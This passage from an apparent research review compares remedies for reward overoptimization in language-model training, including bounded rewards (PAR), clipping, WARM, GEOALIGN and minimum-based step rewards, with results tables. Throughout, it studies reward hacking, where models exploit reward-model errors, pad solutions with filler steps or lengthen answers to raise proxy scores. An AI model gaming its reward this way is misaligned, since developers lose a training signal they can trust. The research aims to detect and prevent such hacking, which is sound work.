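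The bound has to apply to each response's score. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a sigmoid to the policy's average reward doesn't help, because a few responses with extreme scores can still raise the average with little change to the policy, while the other responses stay as good as they were at the start. Moskovitz and colleagues' constraints also apply to averages, so they can be exploited in the same way unless something bounds the individual scores.

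Whether this happens in practice is less clear. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that the larger model would overrate. Producing the best one 1% of the time would take a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

These tests measured rewards rather than errors, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent of true quality. They also note that the catastrophic policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, so training may not find them. Their theorem gives a good reason to bound rewards, but the overoptimization researchers have observed may have more ordinary causes.

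### Bounded rewards since 2025

Fu and colleagues ran the main recent test of bounding a single reward. Their centred sigmoid, which they call Preference as Reward (PAR), did better than the log-sigmoid transform after one pass through the data. They also compared PAR with several other remedies on Gemma2-2B. The table gives length-corrected win rates against the starting model, whose average response length was 899.

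| Remedy | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Standardize with the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clip to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.00% | 3,096 |
| Average the weights of five reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescale between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Centred sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping failed even though it limits every reward, probably because its ceiling follows the running mean and so rises as scores increase during training. Fu and colleagues' fixed ceiling did reduce overoptimization.

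They then trained with the three best methods for a second pass. Win rates declined under WARM and min-max rescaling but stayed high and fairly stable under PAR. PAR therefore has the best evidence of these remedies for long training, although the test covered one small model and one dataset.

Bounding the rewards helps partly because very large rewards are hard for PPO's critic to predict, and a bound limits their variance. This explanation fits PAR's smaller advantage under GRPO, which has no critic. It could also help explain why the log-sigmoid, whose rewards have no lower bound, did worse in PPO.

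PAR doesn't always prevent overoptimization. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B with GRPO on the raw reward, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while the measured reward kept rising. With PAR, the win rate also fell, to about 62%, while the measured reward kept rising. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, reached about 74%.

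Fu and colleagues also checked their automated judge against people. Two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of responses. One preferred the trained model's response in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%. The two agreed on 78% of the pairs. These results make a large error by the judge less likely, but the sample covers only PAR with one model.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model that produced only a number was overoptimized within 200 steps in every round of training, even though updating it between rounds brought it back in line with expert judgements.

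The paper also proposes a check, which developers can run before training, that measures how closely the advantages from the proxy reward match those from expert rewards on the same responses. It applies the same idea as the covariance law, with true quality in place of one criterion. A developer could use it to compare a sum with a product on one set of sampled responses. It would predict only the start of training, because the responses and their errors change as the model does.

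### Random errors and shared errors

*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared PAR with a method that tries to identify unreliable rewards. For each prompt, the method pairs responses that received different rewards and measures the direction from the lower-scoring response to the higher-scoring one in the language model's internal representation. Most of these directions roughly agree after a learned projection. The method treats responses as suspect if their directions differ sharply from the rest, and replaces them with other responses to the same prompt.

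The researchers trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO. The dialogue results are average scores from an AI judge, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mathematics results are average accuracies.

| Method | Dialogue, 1.7B | Dialogue, 4B | Mathematics, 1.7B | Mathematics, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.835 | 0.867 | 39.8% | 54.8% |
| PAR | 0.849 | 0.876 | 39.3% | 55.0% |
| GEOALIGN | 0.889 | 0.889 | 40.4% | 55.9% |

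PAR improved slightly on GRPO in dialogue. A method that filters responses by reward did slightly better than PAR on both models, although the text describes PAR as the strongest existing method. GEOALIGN had the highest score in every column.

In the mathematics experiments, each answer was either right or wrong, so the responses to a prompt had at most two different rewards. A sigmoid turns these into two other values in the same order, and GRPO's standardization then removes the difference between the original and transformed rewards. PAR and GRPO should therefore have trained essentially the same model, and the gaps of 0.5 and 0.2 points between them probably reflect chance. GEOALIGN's lead of 0.6 points over GRPO on the smaller model is hardly larger, so it may also reflect chance.

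Zhou and colleagues also deliberately corrupted some of the rewards. In mathematics, they reversed the reward for 5% of the responses. In dialogue, they replaced a corrupted response's reward with the highest in its group if it was below the group's average, and with the lowest if it was above.

| Method | Mathematics, 5% corrupted | Dialogue, 5% corrupted | Dialogue, 10% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
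| GRPO | 37.0% | 0.0826 | 0.0808 |
| PAR | 36.6% | 0.0824 | 0.0814 |
| GEOALIGN | 38.2% | 0.0833 | 0.0820 |

The dialogue figures here are reward model scores rather than judgements. PAR gave almost no protection, as the example of response D would suggest. The corrupted rewards were attached to the wrong responses, which a bound can't correct. They were not unusually large, because each one matched another reward in its group.

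GEOALIGN did better because it uses information beyond the scores. But it relies on agreement among the responses in a batch, and the reward errors in Zhou and colleagues' work were random. If a reward model favours lists in general, most of the directions will point towards lists, and GEOALIGN could treat an accurate reward for a plain answer as the outlier. It is therefore likely to have the same weakness as an ensemble.

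### Minimum rules under training pressure

Using a minimum instead of a sum has helped with a related problem in training models to reason. Some reward models score each step of a solution, and adding up these scores lets a model earn more by writing extra steps that look good. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes research that identifies this summing as a main cause of reward hacking with such reward models. Valuing each step by the lowest reward still to come substantially reduced the hacking. An earlier survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), lists this method as PURE.

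Suppose a solution has steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Adding five filler steps that each score 0.5 raises the sum from 2.0 to 4.5 but leaves the minimum at 0.2. This advantage of the minimum doesn't carry over directly to helpfulness and harmlessness, because a language model can't add new criteria to its reward. It can still raise the minimum by finding an error in the reward model that gives the lowest score. Training on the minimum directs the search toward that reward model, since no other score affects the reward.

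There is less evidence on products under long training. The search agent's results are mixed because training with the weighted sum collapsed in some runs but not in others. Coste and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps, but they tested a minimum over models of the same criterion. Fu and colleagues tested a single bounded reward in their second pass. A direct test would train the same model separately on a sum, a product and a minimum of the same bounded scores until quality starts to fall. It would also need judges that don't share the reward models' training data, because otherwise a response like D could count as a success under all three rules.
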